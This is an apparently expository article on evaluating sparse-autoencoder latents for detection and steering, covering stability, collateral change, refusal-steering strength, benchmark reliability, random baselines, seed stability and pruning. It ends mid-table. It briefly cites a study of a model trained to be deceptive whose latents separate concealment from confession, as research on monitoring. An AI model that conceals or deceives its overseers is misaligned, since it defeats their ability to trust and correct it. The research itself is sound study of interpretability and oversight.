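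The formula is a first-order estimate, so it can't predict when steering will activate an inactive latent. In the example, the second latent's gradient is zero on (2, 1) because ReLU is flat below its threshold. The formula therefore predicts no change, but the latent rises from 0 to 3.

The length of a push is therefore a poor predictor of the damage it will do. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* compares sets of three latents, matched so that the same coefficient produced a push of almost the same length. With a coefficient of −500, one set made 3 of 72 outputs degenerate, and another made 39 of 72 degenerate.

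### Stability and collateral change as numbers

Duan measures two properties of each latent. Stability describes how similar the effect of steering is across texts. Steering the latent in a text changes the model's scores for all possible next tokens, and these changes form a vector. Duan averages the vectors over the texts, takes the cosine between each one and the average, and defines stability as the mean of these cosines. If steering always changes the scores in the same direction, stability is 1. If it changes them by (1, 0) in one text and (0, 1) in another, the average is (0.5, 0.5) and stability is 0.71.

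Duan's main screening test uses absolute stability, which ignores the sign of each cosine. Suppose steering changes the scores by (3, 0) in one text and (−1, 0) in another. The average change is (1, 0), and the cosines with it are 1 and −1, so signed stability is 0 but absolute stability is 1. A latent can therefore get a perfect absolute score even if steering it does the opposite of what a user wants in some texts.

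To measure collateral change, Duan applies a second SAE at a later layer and counts how many of its frequently active latents change by more than 0.05 when a latent is steered. Duan then divides this count by the average length of the change in token scores to get collateral change per unit of effect. For example, a latent that changes 12 later latents and produces a token-score change with an average length of 4 gets a value of 3.

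This count includes changes the user wanted. If steering with a "biological weapons" latent activates a later latent for the same concept, that activation counts as collateral. The divisor also includes every change in the token scores, wanted or not. The measure shows how widely an intervention spreads inside the model, which is only indirect evidence of harm to the model's answers.

Low stability seems to be common. Hoang and Chatterjee (2026) found in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* that few latents have a consistent effect along a single direction, in every type of SAE they examined. Latents tied to fixed information, such as facts, more often had structured effects, though these usually spanned several directions. Latents tied to context-dependent operations mostly had diffuse effects. A latent can therefore be interpretable and influence the model without giving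 a user a stable direction for steering.

### Predicting side effects before steering

Measuring these properties directly requires steering with every candidate latent on many texts. Duan tested whether statistics that take less compute could replace some of that work, using 300 latents in each of four combinations of model and SAE. The texts were 48-token Wikipedia passages. Some strongly activated the latent, some activated it weakly or not at all, and some were chosen at random. Duan added 1.0 times the decoder direction at the last token and recorded stability and collateral change.

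The statistics fall into four groups, none of which requires steering:

- geometry, such as the lengths of the encoder and decoder directions, the angle between them, and decoder crowding, which is the average absolute cosine between a latent's decoder direction and those of its nearest neighbours
- activation, such as how often and how strongly the latent fires
- co-activation, or which other latents fire at the same time
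- the direct effect on token scores, calculated by passing the decoder direction straight to the model's output layer

A linear model combined the statistics, leaving out those for activation strength. Its predictions had these rank correlations with the measured values for latents it had not been trained on:

| Setting | Signed stability | Number of later latents moved | The same number, predicted from firing frequency alone |
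|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, ReLU | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.00 |
| Pythia-70M, ReLU | 0.59 | 0.61 | −0.05 |
| Gemma-2-2B, JumpReLU | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TopK | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.02 |

If both quantities follow bell curves, a predictor with a correlation of 0.6 ranks about 71% of pairs of latents in the right order, and one with a correlation of 0.4 ranks about 64% correctly. That is far better than firing frequency, but not accurate enough to rule out side effects for any particular latent.

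No statistic worked best in every model. Crowding was the best predictor of collateral change in GPT-2, with a correlation of 0.466. In Pythia and Llama, the size of the direct effect on token scores was a better predictor. In Gemma, the strongest relationship was between stability and the length of the encoder direction. A user with a new model or SAE would therefore have to steer with a sample of its latents first to learn which statistics matter.

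Duan then tested the method as a screen. The linear model learned from some of the latents to predict a combined score for high absolute stability and low collateral change. It ranked the remaining latents, and Duan steered with those at the top ("clean") and bottom ("messy") of the ranking on new texts:

| Setting | Latents per group | Stability: clean / messy | Collateral change per unit of effect: clean / messy |
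|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 32 | 0.610 / 0.538 | 3.49 / 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 30 | 0.879 / 0.803 | 0.682 / 0.707 (no clear difference) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 25 | 0.174 / 0.214 (no clear difference) | 0.433 / 0.450 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25 | 0.220 / 0.212 (no clear difference) | 0.209 / 0.281 |

Both measures improved only in GPT-2, where the improvement in collateral change was not significant under the stricter of two corrections for multiple tests. The stability result in Pythia was statistically strong, but the clean latents also had larger effects on the output, so the two groups were not well matched. In Llama the groups were well matched, and collateral change was about a quarter lower in the clean group. Steering a clean latent changed roughly 2.7 of the 1,024 later latents that Duan monitored, compared with about 3.6 for a messy one.

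Stability stayed low in the two larger models regardless of what the screen predicted. A stability of 0.22 means the effect in a typical text was nearly at right angles to the average effect. Screening can't find stable latents in models that have hardly any, and in Gemma the statistics did not predict absolute stability (correlation 0.03).

Comparing clean latents with randomly chosen ones is more relevant to users than comparing them with the messiest, which users wouldn't otherwise seek out. In Gemma, collateral change was almost the same for the random group (0.434) and the clean group (0.433), so the screen avoided some bad latents but didn't find unusually good ones. In GPT-2, clean latents were more stable than random ones (0.61 against about 0.58), but their lower collateral change could have been due to chance.

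The steering was also very weak. In GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma, the average KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with and without steering was 0.007 or less (zero means identical). Visibly changing what a model writes takes much stronger steering. Duan varied the strength only in GPT-2, where the advantage in stability held from 0.5 to 2.0, but the advantage in collateral change was no longer clear at 2.0.

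The effect of screening also depended on the SAEs' width. When Duan replaced Llama's SAEs with ones four times as wide, with everything else unchanged, the statistics still predicted side effects, but the same screen no longer produced a clear difference in either measure. A screen that used only the direct effect on token scores improved stability, which it had not clearly done with the narrower SAEs.

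### Predicting how much force a latent needs

Khan and colleagues used similar geometry to predict something else, the strength a latent needs before it has a useful effect. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, define this as

α* = the smallest α for which B(α) − B(0) ≥ 0.10

where B(α) is the share of 100 safety-related prompts that the model refuses when someone steers with strength α. They tried eight strengths from 0.25 to 20. The latents were ones that fired more often on safety-related prompts than on neutral text. The researchers also required each latent to have some effect on the model's next-token probabilities, a filter similar to the output score but without a list of expected tokens.

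Their main statistic is neighbour density, the average cosine between a latent's decoder direction and its 50 nearest neighbours. A negative correlation with α* means that crowded latents need less force:

| Model and layer | Depth in the model | Latents that never reached the threshold | Correlation, responsive latents only | Correlation, all latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 77% | 12% | −0.288 | −0.206 |
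| Gemma-2-2B, layer 22 | 85% | 27% | −0.512 | −0.222 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 48% | 3% | −0.546 | −0.523 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 36 | 86% | 46% | −0.327 | −0.258 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | 47% | 0% | −0.188 | −0.188 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 23 | 72% | 0% | −0.220 | −0.220 |

The last column is more useful because a user doesn't know in advance which latents will respond. In that column, the relationship is fairly strong in one of the six rows and weak in the rest. At layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B, close to the output, many steered outputs collapsed and the correlation was not clearly different from zero.

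In Qwen3-8B, there was no relationship among the latents that responded. Across all its latents the correlation was positive, at about 0.28, because the latents that never reached the threshold tended to be crowded. In this model, a rule that favours crowded latents would therefore tend to select ones that don't respond.

Even where the relationship holds, a user can't choose a steering strength from neighbour density. Khan and colleagues' linear models explained almost none of the variation in the size of α*, partly because the values for most latents fell on just a few of the tested strengths. Neighbour density is better suited to deciding which candidates to try first.

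The researchers counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot". An independent judge checked 160 answers, and against its verdicts the search had a precision of 97.9% but a recall of only 57.5%, because it missed refusals worded differently. Khan and colleagues argue that these errors probably make the relationship look weaker than it is. That would follow if the errors were unrelated to crowding, but some latents may produce softly worded refusals more than others, in which case the errors could raise or lower the correlation. At the highest steering strength, the search also matched the judge's verdict on only half of the answers.

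Before calculating refusal rates, they also removed outputs that had collapsed into repetition or nonsense, about 24% of the total at layer 20. A latent could therefore count as easy to steer even if steering it ruined some of the answers. Apart from this filter, the experiment didn't measure side effects. It included no tests like the safe prompts and maths problems on which O'Brien and colleagues' latent did badly.

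### Are latents that need little force less tidy?

To explain their result, Khan and colleagues suggest that steering along a direction with many close neighbours also activates those neighbours. If the neighbours promote refusal too, the model reaches the refusal threshold sooner. In Gemma-2-9B, the neighbours of easily steered latents were on average 3.4 times as closely aligned with a "refusal direction" as the neighbours of other latents. This evidence is partly circular because the researchers defined that direction as the average of the selected latents' decoder directions, so a dense cluster among those latents shifts the average towards the cluster.

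Collateral change also arises when steering activates neighbouring latents. Duan's results for GPT-2 fit this, because steering crowded latents changed more downstream latents. In Pythia, crowded latents were less stable. Choosing the latents that need the weakest steering might therefore mean choosing ones that have more side effects or are less stable.

It might also mean the opposite, because a latent that needs less force disturbs its neighbours less for the same cosine. Suppose a crowded latent has an average cosine of 0.25 with its neighbours and an isolated one has 0.15, both ordinary values for Gemma-2-2B. The table shows how far each push extends along an average neighbour's direction:

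| | Same push of 1 | Push each latent needs |
|---|---|---|
| Crowded latent | 0.25 | 2 × 0.25 = 0.50 |
| Isolated latent | 0.15 | 5 × 0.15 = 0.75 |

The crowded latent has more side effects than the isolated one when both are pushed equally, as in Duan's experiment, but fewer when each is pushed just hard enough to have the same effect on refusals. If the isolated latent needed a push of only 3, its side-effect figure would be 0.45, again lower than the crowded latent's. Duan's division by effect size doesn't settle which latent is better to steer, because it counts any change in the token scores rather than the change a user wants.

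The side effects of steering also depend on what the neighbouring latents represent. If a refusal latent's neighbours are also refusal latents, activating them is part of the intended effect. But a "biological weapons" latent might have neighbours for vaccines and crop diseases, so steering with it could bring those subjects into the model's answers.

Neither study measured both force and off-target effects on the same latents. Khan and colleagues propose to do this in future work by measuring each latent's off-target effects twice, once at the smallest steering strength that works for that latent and once at a low strength used for all latents.

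## How far can a screening result itself be trusted?

Many published scores, including those in SAEBench, describe a whole SAE by averaging over its latents or over many tasks. They can help someone choose between SAEs, but they give little information about any one latent.

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, measured SAEBench's interpretability score five times on a Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents, drawing 1,000 latents at random each time. The five average scores had a mean of 0.839 and a standard deviation of 0.004. With the same 1,000 latents every time, the standard deviation fell to 0.002, so most of the variation came from the choice of latents. That choice would cause this much variation if the scores of single latents had a standard deviation of about 0.11. The average is therefore precise to about one percentage point, while a single latent's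 score typically differs from it by around ten.

An individual latent's score is also imprecise because it is based on only 14 passages. If the judge's long-run accuracy on a latent were 84%, a single test could easily give a score of 71% or 93%.

Averages of reconstruction quality can also hide faulty latents. Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, point out that a score of 0.99 is possible even when 5% of latents behave wrongly, provided the others compensate. In an SAE with 65,000 latents, that would be 3,250.

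### Repeating the same evaluation

Chanin, who co-wrote SAEBench, audited six of its evaluations in May 2026. Two of them, sparse probing and sae-probes, pick the latents that best fit a labelled task and train a small classifier on them. Sparse probing uses five datasets, and sae-probes uses the 113 tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues collected. RAVEL measures whether an edit to the latents can change one fact about an entity, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there. The other three are the interpretability score, Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) and Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR).

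In the first part of the audit, Chanin ran each evaluation five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. The SAE never changed, so any difference between runs was noise. From the standard deviation s of the five runs, Chanin calculated a minimum reliable difference:

D = t × s × √2 ≈ 3.93s

The factor √2 accounts for the noise in both scores being compared. The factor t is 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of s. If two SAEs are equally good, their scores will differ by more than D only about 5% of the time.

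| Evaluation | Average score | s | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Interpretability score | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

Suppose two SAEs have accuracies of 0.763 and 0.770 on one-latent sae-probes. The difference of 0.007 is above the noise threshold of 0.004, so it is probably not noise. If the same SAEs score 0.094 and 0.160 on TPP with 50 latents, the second score is 70% higher, but the difference of 0.066 is below that metric's threshold of 0.083, so it could easily be noise.

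The threshold of 0.004 applies to an average over 113 tasks, and someone testing one latent on one task needs a much larger difference. An accuracy of 76% on 500 test texts has a standard error of about 1.9 percentage points, so two latents tested on separate sets of 500 texts would have to differ by about 5 points for the difference to be distinguished from sampling noise.

These thresholds also don't account for random variation between SAE training runs. To measure it, Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE from three random seeds each and scored them repeatedly during training. Only seven of 34 metrics showed a difference between the variants that Chanin could confidently distinguish from chance: four measures of reconstruction, sae-probes with one and with five latents, and one of RAVEL's scores. On one-latent sparse probing and several versions of TPP and SCR, a different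 variant scored best with each seed, so a researcher who trained each variant once would have picked one largely by luck.

### What TPP and SCR measure, and how they failed

TPP and SCR test what happens when someone ablates latents, so they seem especially relevant to steering.

TPP starts with a probe for each of several related classes, such as four professions. For one profession, a program finds the N latents whose ablation most reduces the accuracy of that profession's probe. It ablates them and subtracts the average accuracy loss of the other three probes from the loss of that probe. If the probe for nurses loses 20 percentage points and the others lose 5 on average, the score is 0.15. A high score means a few latents carry information about nurses but little about the other professions.

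SCR starts with a deliberately biased probe. For example, every doctor in its training data might be a man and everyone else a woman, so the probe can use gender to recognise doctors. SCR then ablates the N latents most associated with gender and tests the probe on balanced data. If the biased probe is 60% accurate, an unbiased one is 90% accurate, and ablation raises the biased probe to 75%, then ablation has closed half the gap and the score is 0.5.

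Chanin checked both against SAEs of known quality, using artificial activations from SynthSAEBench, whose true features are known. The 35 SAEs covered five kinds and seven levels of L0. Chanin measured their quality by matching decoder directions to true features and averaging the cosines. These are the rank correlations between that quality and each evaluation:

| Evaluation | Fewest latents | Most latents |
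|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (1 or 16 latents) | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| TPP (10 or 500 latents) | −0.03 | 0.60 |
| SCR (10 or 500 latents) | 0.65 | −0.64 |

With the standard setting of ten latents, TPP was unrelated to quality. It was more strongly related to quality on features too rare for the SAEs to have learned, where a good evaluation should show no relationship. Chanin suggests TPP responds to some kind of mixing between features that have latents and features that don't. SCR looks acceptable with ten latents, but an artificial SAE with exactly the right directions and values scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. In other versions of the artificial data, SCR's correlation with quality ranged from 0.90 to −0.10.

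TPP and SCR also failed when Chanin followed four SAEs through training on Gemma-2-2B. With 500 latents, both scores fell as training went on, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. With ten latents, SCR still fell for two of the four SAEs.

The audit provides stronger evidence that these scores fail than it does for why they fail. One cause is that TPP is close to zero when few latents are ablated, so much of the score is noise. Both scores also depend heavily on how the program trains its probes. Raising the number of examples per training step from 16 to 64 substantially weakened SCR's correlation with quality. Chanin recommends against using either score.

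Sparse probing did better in the audit, but its scores saturate. With 16 latents, nearly every trained SAE classified the artificial features with an accuracy above 0.99, although the SAEs' average cosine similarities with the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

Chanin left the absorption score out of the audit because it measures one particular failure, not general quality. The audit therefore provides no evidence for or against the score.

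### Scores that ignore the decoder

Another of Chanin's checks bears directly on steering. In a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents, Chanin shuffled the decoder directions, so that each latent kept its encoder but received the decoder direction of some other latent. Steering with the "biological weapons" latent of such an SAE would push the model towards an unrelated concept. For comparison, Chanin also tested an SAE with random weights and the same L0:

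| Evaluation | Original | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes, five latents | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Interpretability score | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

The first three scores did not change because they depend only on the latents' activations, so a high score on any of them is no evidence that a latent will steer well. The last three fell sharply, so TPP and SCR can be used to detect severe damage to a decoder, although they are unreliable for ranking intact SAEs.

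The random SAE scored about 0.74 on both probing evaluations, so comparing a trained SAE's score of 0.76 with the 0.5 expected from guessing would greatly overstate how much it had learned.

### Finding a good latent by chance

If 16,384 latents each fire at random on half of all texts, each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of classifying ten labelled texts perfectly, so about 16 will do so by chance.

With twenty texts the chance is 1 in 1,048,576, and the expected number of perfect latents falls to about 0.016. But the best latent will still look impressive:

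| Labelled texts | Expected number of perfect latents | Typical result for the best latent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 | 10 right |
| 20 | 0.016 | 18 right |
| 100 | practically 0 | about 69 right |

On new texts, every one of these latents would be right half the time.

The remedy is to select the latent on some texts and evaluate it on others. If the user splits the twenty texts in half, about 16 latents will again classify the first ten perfectly. The user picks one of these and tests it on the other ten, where it will get about five right. A latent selected and evaluated on all twenty would have seemed 90% accurate.

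The second set is no longer an independent check if the user keeps reusing it. If the user tries all 16 candidates on it and keeps the best, there is a 59% chance that this latent gets at least eight of the ten right, even if every candidate is only guessing. The same problem affects anything else the user chooses by looking at results, including the threshold, the layer and the steering strength. Wu, Arora and colleagues avoided this in AxBench by splitting their instructions into two sets.

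A latent can also fit the labels because of an accidental pattern in the data, as with the latent that tracked text length. New texts from the same source may contain the same pattern, so a separate evaluation set helps most when it comes from the setting where the user will apply the latent.

### SAEs with random parts

Researchers often take good benchmark scores as evidence that an SAE has learned the model's own concepts. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this by training SAEs that could learn only in part:

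- With a frozen decoder, every decoder direction keeps its random starting value, and only the encoder learns.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, each decoder direction can move, but it must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.
- With a frozen encoder, the encoder directions stay random, and only the thresholds and the decoder learn.

They trained these baselines and ordinary SAEs on 500 million tokens, using two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B. For layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with the batch version of TopK and an L0 of 160, the average scores over three seeds were:

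| SAE | Variance explained | One-latent probing | Editing (RAVEL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Interpretability scores were also close, at 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. Even with a frozen encoder, about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

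Korznikov and colleagues' claim that their baselines match trained SAEs holds only if one takes the best baseline for each score. The soft-frozen decoder matched the trained SAE on editing and nearly matched it on interpretability, while the frozen decoder came closest on probing. No baseline did well on every score. Out of 30 statistical comparisons per score, trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 on reconstruction, 21 on one-latent probing and 20 on editing. Each comparison used only three seeds, so the remaining comparisons don't show that the baselines performed as well as trained SAEs.

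The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a concept at right angles to that starting point. Raising the minimum cosine to 0.95, which reduces that 0.6 to 0.31, lowered the editing score from 0.728 to 0.681 and the probing score from 0.659 to 0.637. The decoder's freedom to learn therefore explains some of the baseline's success, but apparently not most of it.

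The comparison matters less for detection than it may seem, because the encoder was trained without restriction in both decoder baselines, so their latents could come to fire on real concepts. If a latent with a random decoder direction reliably detects a concept on new texts, it still works as a detector. The results do weaken the argument that a latent must be meaningful because its SAE scores well. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of the evaluations rather than a verdict against SAEs.

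Other work complicates the result without refuting it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, cites an experiment by Makelov and colleagues in which a model has to name the right person after text such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". Editing a few latents to control the model's answer worked markedly worse with a frozen random decoder than with a trained one. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) reports that, on scores based on the effects of ablation, a trained SAE scored 2.1 times as high as an untrained one but only 1.19 times as high as a soft-frozen one, and its advantage depended on how tight the constraint was.

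In a more extreme test, the language model itself has random weights. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that SAEs trained on such models often have interpretability and reconstruction scores similar to those of SAEs for trained models. This may be because even random layers preserve information about the input token, and a latent that fires on one token is easy to label.

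### Retraining with another seed

Two SAEs trained on the same model and data can learn different latents because their initial random weights differ. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30% of the latents in a Llama 3 8B SAE with about 131,000 latents were shared across seeds. They conclude that an SAE offers a useful way to divide up activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

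*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) measured recurrence for each latent separately. The study trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. For each latent, it counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a latent whose decoder direction had a cosine of at least 0.7 with that latent's own. If the directions were random, the best match would typically have a cosine of only about 0.14.

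On average, a latent recurred in about 75% of the other SAEs. About 52% of the latents recurred in at least 95% of the SAEs, and about 10% in at most 5%. The proportions depend on the kind of SAE:

| Kind of SAE | L0 | Variance explained | Almost always recur | Almost never recur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
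| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

Longer training helped, but after ten billion tokens, ten times the usual amount, about 8% of the TopK latents still almost never recurred.

A user can't usually retrain a published SAE dozens of times to see which latents are stable, but a latent's label can hint at it. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the labels of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%. GPT-5 could tell the two groups apart from the label alone with 88% accuracy. Unstable latents also fired less than half as often as stable ones. Removing them changed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents.

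An unstable latent can still reflect real structure in the activations. The unstable latents of different SAEs lay in much the same region of activation space, as if each SAE had divided that region differently. In an artificial example with 20 features confined to a plane, the SAEs found the plane, but a given latent recurred only about 25% of the time.

Retraining an SAE can expose a problem that doesn't show up in interpretability scores. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few latents were stable, but their labels could still score highly. Reconstruction quality can't replace retraining as a check. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports that, with limited compute, training can appear to have converged while the similarity between decoders stays within 1.5% of chance.

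A latent that recurs across SAEs still needs to be tested on its concept. It could recur in every SAE and miss the same instances each time, because the pressure towards absorption does not depend on the seed. An unstable latent that has passed a test on new texts can be a good detector in the SAE where the user tested it, but its results don't carry over to a latent with the same label in another SAE.

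### When the model changes

Companies often prune a model before deployment, setting many of its weights to zero so that it takes less compute to run. Pruning changes the activations that an SAE receives, so a latent that passed its tests on the original model may behave differently on the pruned one.

The effect of pruning depends on which weights it removes. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights, whereas Wanda also considers the size of each weight's inputs. Suppose one weight is 0.1 with a typical input of 50, and another is 0.5 with a typical input of 1. The first contributes 5 to the activation and the second contributes 0.5. Magnitude pruning would remove the first, while Wanda would remove the second and change the activation much less.

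*When Pruning Meets Interpretability* generalises this example. Gupte, Zhang and Khalili prove an upper bound on an SAE's reconstruction error after pruning, and the bound grows with the average squared change in the activations. In their experiments on four models, magnitude pruning did the most damage, and the middle layers were the most sensitive for every pruning method. Part of this evidence comes from TPP and SCR, so it is weaker than it appears. The proof also assumes that a small change in the activation can cause only a small change in the SAE's output. That isn't true of a JumpReLU SAE, where a latent just above its threshold can drop to zero after a tiny change.

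*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reports that an existing SAE for Gemma 3 1B left 1.1% of the variance in the original model's activations unexplained. This rose to 2.4% after Wanda removed half the weights, and to 7.7% after magnitude pruning. A user who checked only reconstruction might accept either result and miss that magnitude pruning also cut the average number of active latents from 11.4 to 4.5. A detector built on one of the silenced latents would have lost much of its recall.

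The paper concludes that people who prune with Wanda can keep their existing SAEs, at least at moderate levels of pruning. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) reached a similar conclusion for GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B, where SAEs from the original models worked only slightly worse than SAEs trained on the pruned ones. Both conclusions are about whole SAEs, so a particular latent may still lose precision or recall. The studies also don't show what happens under quantization, another common compression method, which stores a model's weights with fewer digits.

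There is less evidence on fine-tuning, in which developers train a finished model further on a particular task. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) compares the values of latents at one layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before and after fine-tuning on mathematical reasoning. Most of the change was in a small subset of latents, which seemed tied to specific abilities. A latent might therefore still work after fine-tuning if its concept is unrelated to the new training data, but would be more likely to fail if its concept is close to that data.

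*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) applies fixed SAEs to a small Gemma 3 model fine-tuned on four tasks, to find the latents that each task disrupts. It treats any change in a latent's output as a real change in the model's representations, because the SAE stays the same. But a very small shift in the activation can make a latent near its threshold start or stop firing, so a change in its output may be weak evidence that the model represents the concept differently. A change in a latent's values also doesn't show that it has become a worse detector, since it may still rank texts in the same order. To check whether it has, a user has to repeat the original test on the fine-tuned model, using the same labelled texts and threshold.

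Even when the model and the SAE stay the same, small changes to the input can alter latent activations.

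## How should screening results change the decision?

Screening is only worth the effort if the results can change what someone does with a latent. The following sequence of decisions is a synthesis of the evidence so far, not an established standard:

1. Define the concept and the cost of each error.
2. Test the latent on data like the data it will meet in use.
3. Compare it with the best alternative on the same data.
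4. Accept, restrict or reject it, separately for detection and for steering.

Researchers should define the concept before they look at labels, because they may otherwise be tempted to adjust it to fit an attractive latent. The definition should settle borderline cases, such as whether a history of the Soviet weapons programme counts as "biological weapons".

How good the latent has to be depends on the consequences of its mistakes. Suppose it takes five minutes to check a flagged message, and catching a true case is worth two hours of work. Checking is worthwhile if at least one flag in 24 is correct, a precision of about 4%. If the system blocks messages without a check, every false alarm affects a user, and the company might demand a precision of 90%. People who use the latent for steering can set limits in advance, such as the largest acceptable drop in accuracy on unrelated questions.

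Test data should match real use in language, length and the part of the conversation that the detector reads. *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession* gives an example from a model trained to be deceptive. Forty-three latents activated differently when the model concealed something than when it confessed, even after a strict correction for testing many latents. The difference also appeared in other releases of the dataset, but only in the assistant's responses. It disappeared when the analysis pooled activations over whole conversations, so a monitor that reads whole conversations could miss it.

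A user can restrict how a latent is used by raising the threshold, narrowing the range of texts, steering less strongly or having a person check every flag. The decision applies only to the model, SAE, setting and kind of input that the user tested.

### What each test can change

A failed test often counts against only one of the two uses:

| Test | If it fails: detection | If it fails: steering | What a pass leaves unproved |
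|---|---|---|---|
| Near misses | too many false alarms; raise the threshold or reject | the label may be too broad | recall, and any effect on the output |
| Recall on examples found without the latent | reject if misses are costly | ablation will leave the concept in place on some texts | recall on other kinds of text |
| Paraphrases | results near the threshold are unstable | ablation will be patchy | recall of the whole concept |
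| Comparison with a probe | use the probe | no consequence | accuracy after the data change |
| Output score or intervention attribution | no consequence | a poor candidate | the right concept, and side effects |
| Steering at full strength on real prompts | no consequence | reject at that strength | other prompts and strengths |
| Unrelated tasks | no consequence | weaken the push, limit it to some prompts, or reject | abilities that nobody tested |
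| Random latents as controls | the good result may be luck | any push of that size may have the same effect | that the label is right |

The quick tests can come first, since they are meant to remove poor candidates. Passing them is not enough to accept a latent, because none of them measures the latent's errors in the setting where someone will use it.

### A detection case

Suppose 100 out of 100,000 messages are true cases, and a latent has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It catches 80 true cases and raises 999 false alarms among the other 99,900 messages. Its precision is 80/1,079, or 7.4%. In general,

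precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

where r is the recall, p is the share of messages that are true cases, and f is the false-positive rate. With the same recall, different false-positive rates give:

| False-positive rate | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 999 | 7.4% |
| 0.1% | about 100 | 44% |
| 0.01% | about 10 | 89% |

To block messages automatically with a precision of about 89%, the company would need evidence that the false-positive rate is no higher than 0.01%. Suppose it tests the latent on 3,000 harmless messages and sees no false alarms. A latent with a true false-positive rate of 0.1% would get this result about 5% of the time, so the company could conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 0.1%. Precision could still be as low as 44%. With zero false alarms in n messages, the 95% upper limit on the rate is roughly 3/n, so the company would need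 about 30,000 harmless messages with no false alarms to support a limit of 0.01%.

A latent whose true false-alarm rate exactly meets the 0.01% target would probably fail this larger test. It would raise about three false alarms in 30,000 messages on average, with only a 5% chance of raising none. With a true rate of 0.001%, the chance of raising none is about 74%. A single false alarm moves the upper limit to about 0.016%.

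The company can run the latent on all 30,000 messages from ordinary traffic and label only the flagged ones. If one message in 1,000 is a true case, a good latent would flag about 25. But the messages have to be reasonably independent, because 30,000 copies of the same automated notice would provide hardly any more evidence than one.

Recall is harder to measure because true cases are rare in ordinary traffic. If the latent catches 16 out of 20 true cases, the 95% confidence interval for its recall runs from about 58% to 92%. With 80 out of 100, it runs from about 71% to 87%. To find 100 true cases, the company needs another source, such as user complaints. Those cases may be easier to recognise than unreported ones, which would make the measured recall too high.

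The company should then try a trained probe on the same messages, with thresholds set so that both detectors flag the same number. Suppose that, among 100 true cases, the probe alone catches 12 and the latent alone catches 4. Only these 16 cases help to choose between them. If the two detectors were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time, so the probe is probably better, but the company might want more cases.

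If the latent's false-positive rate is 1%, the company should reject it for automatic blocking but could still use it to choose messages for human review. Checking 1,079 messages at five minutes each takes about 90 hours, or 67 minutes per true case. That is less than the two hours a caught case is worth, so the latent is acceptable for this restricted use unless the probe can do the same job with less work.

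Another option is to pass the flagged messages to a second classifier. If it also flags 95% of the true cases and 1% of the false alarms, 76 true cases and about 10 false alarms remain, for a precision of 88%. This assumes that the second classifier is no more likely to flag the latent's false alarms than other harmless messages, but both might wrongly flag a vaccine researcher's question.

### A steering case

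Suppose a museum wants its assistant to bring up local history more often when visitors ask about the exhibits, but not when they ask about opening hours or toilets. It tests three latents. All the figures in this example are invented:

| | Detection of local history (AUC) | Mentions it when relevant | Mentions it when irrelevant | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
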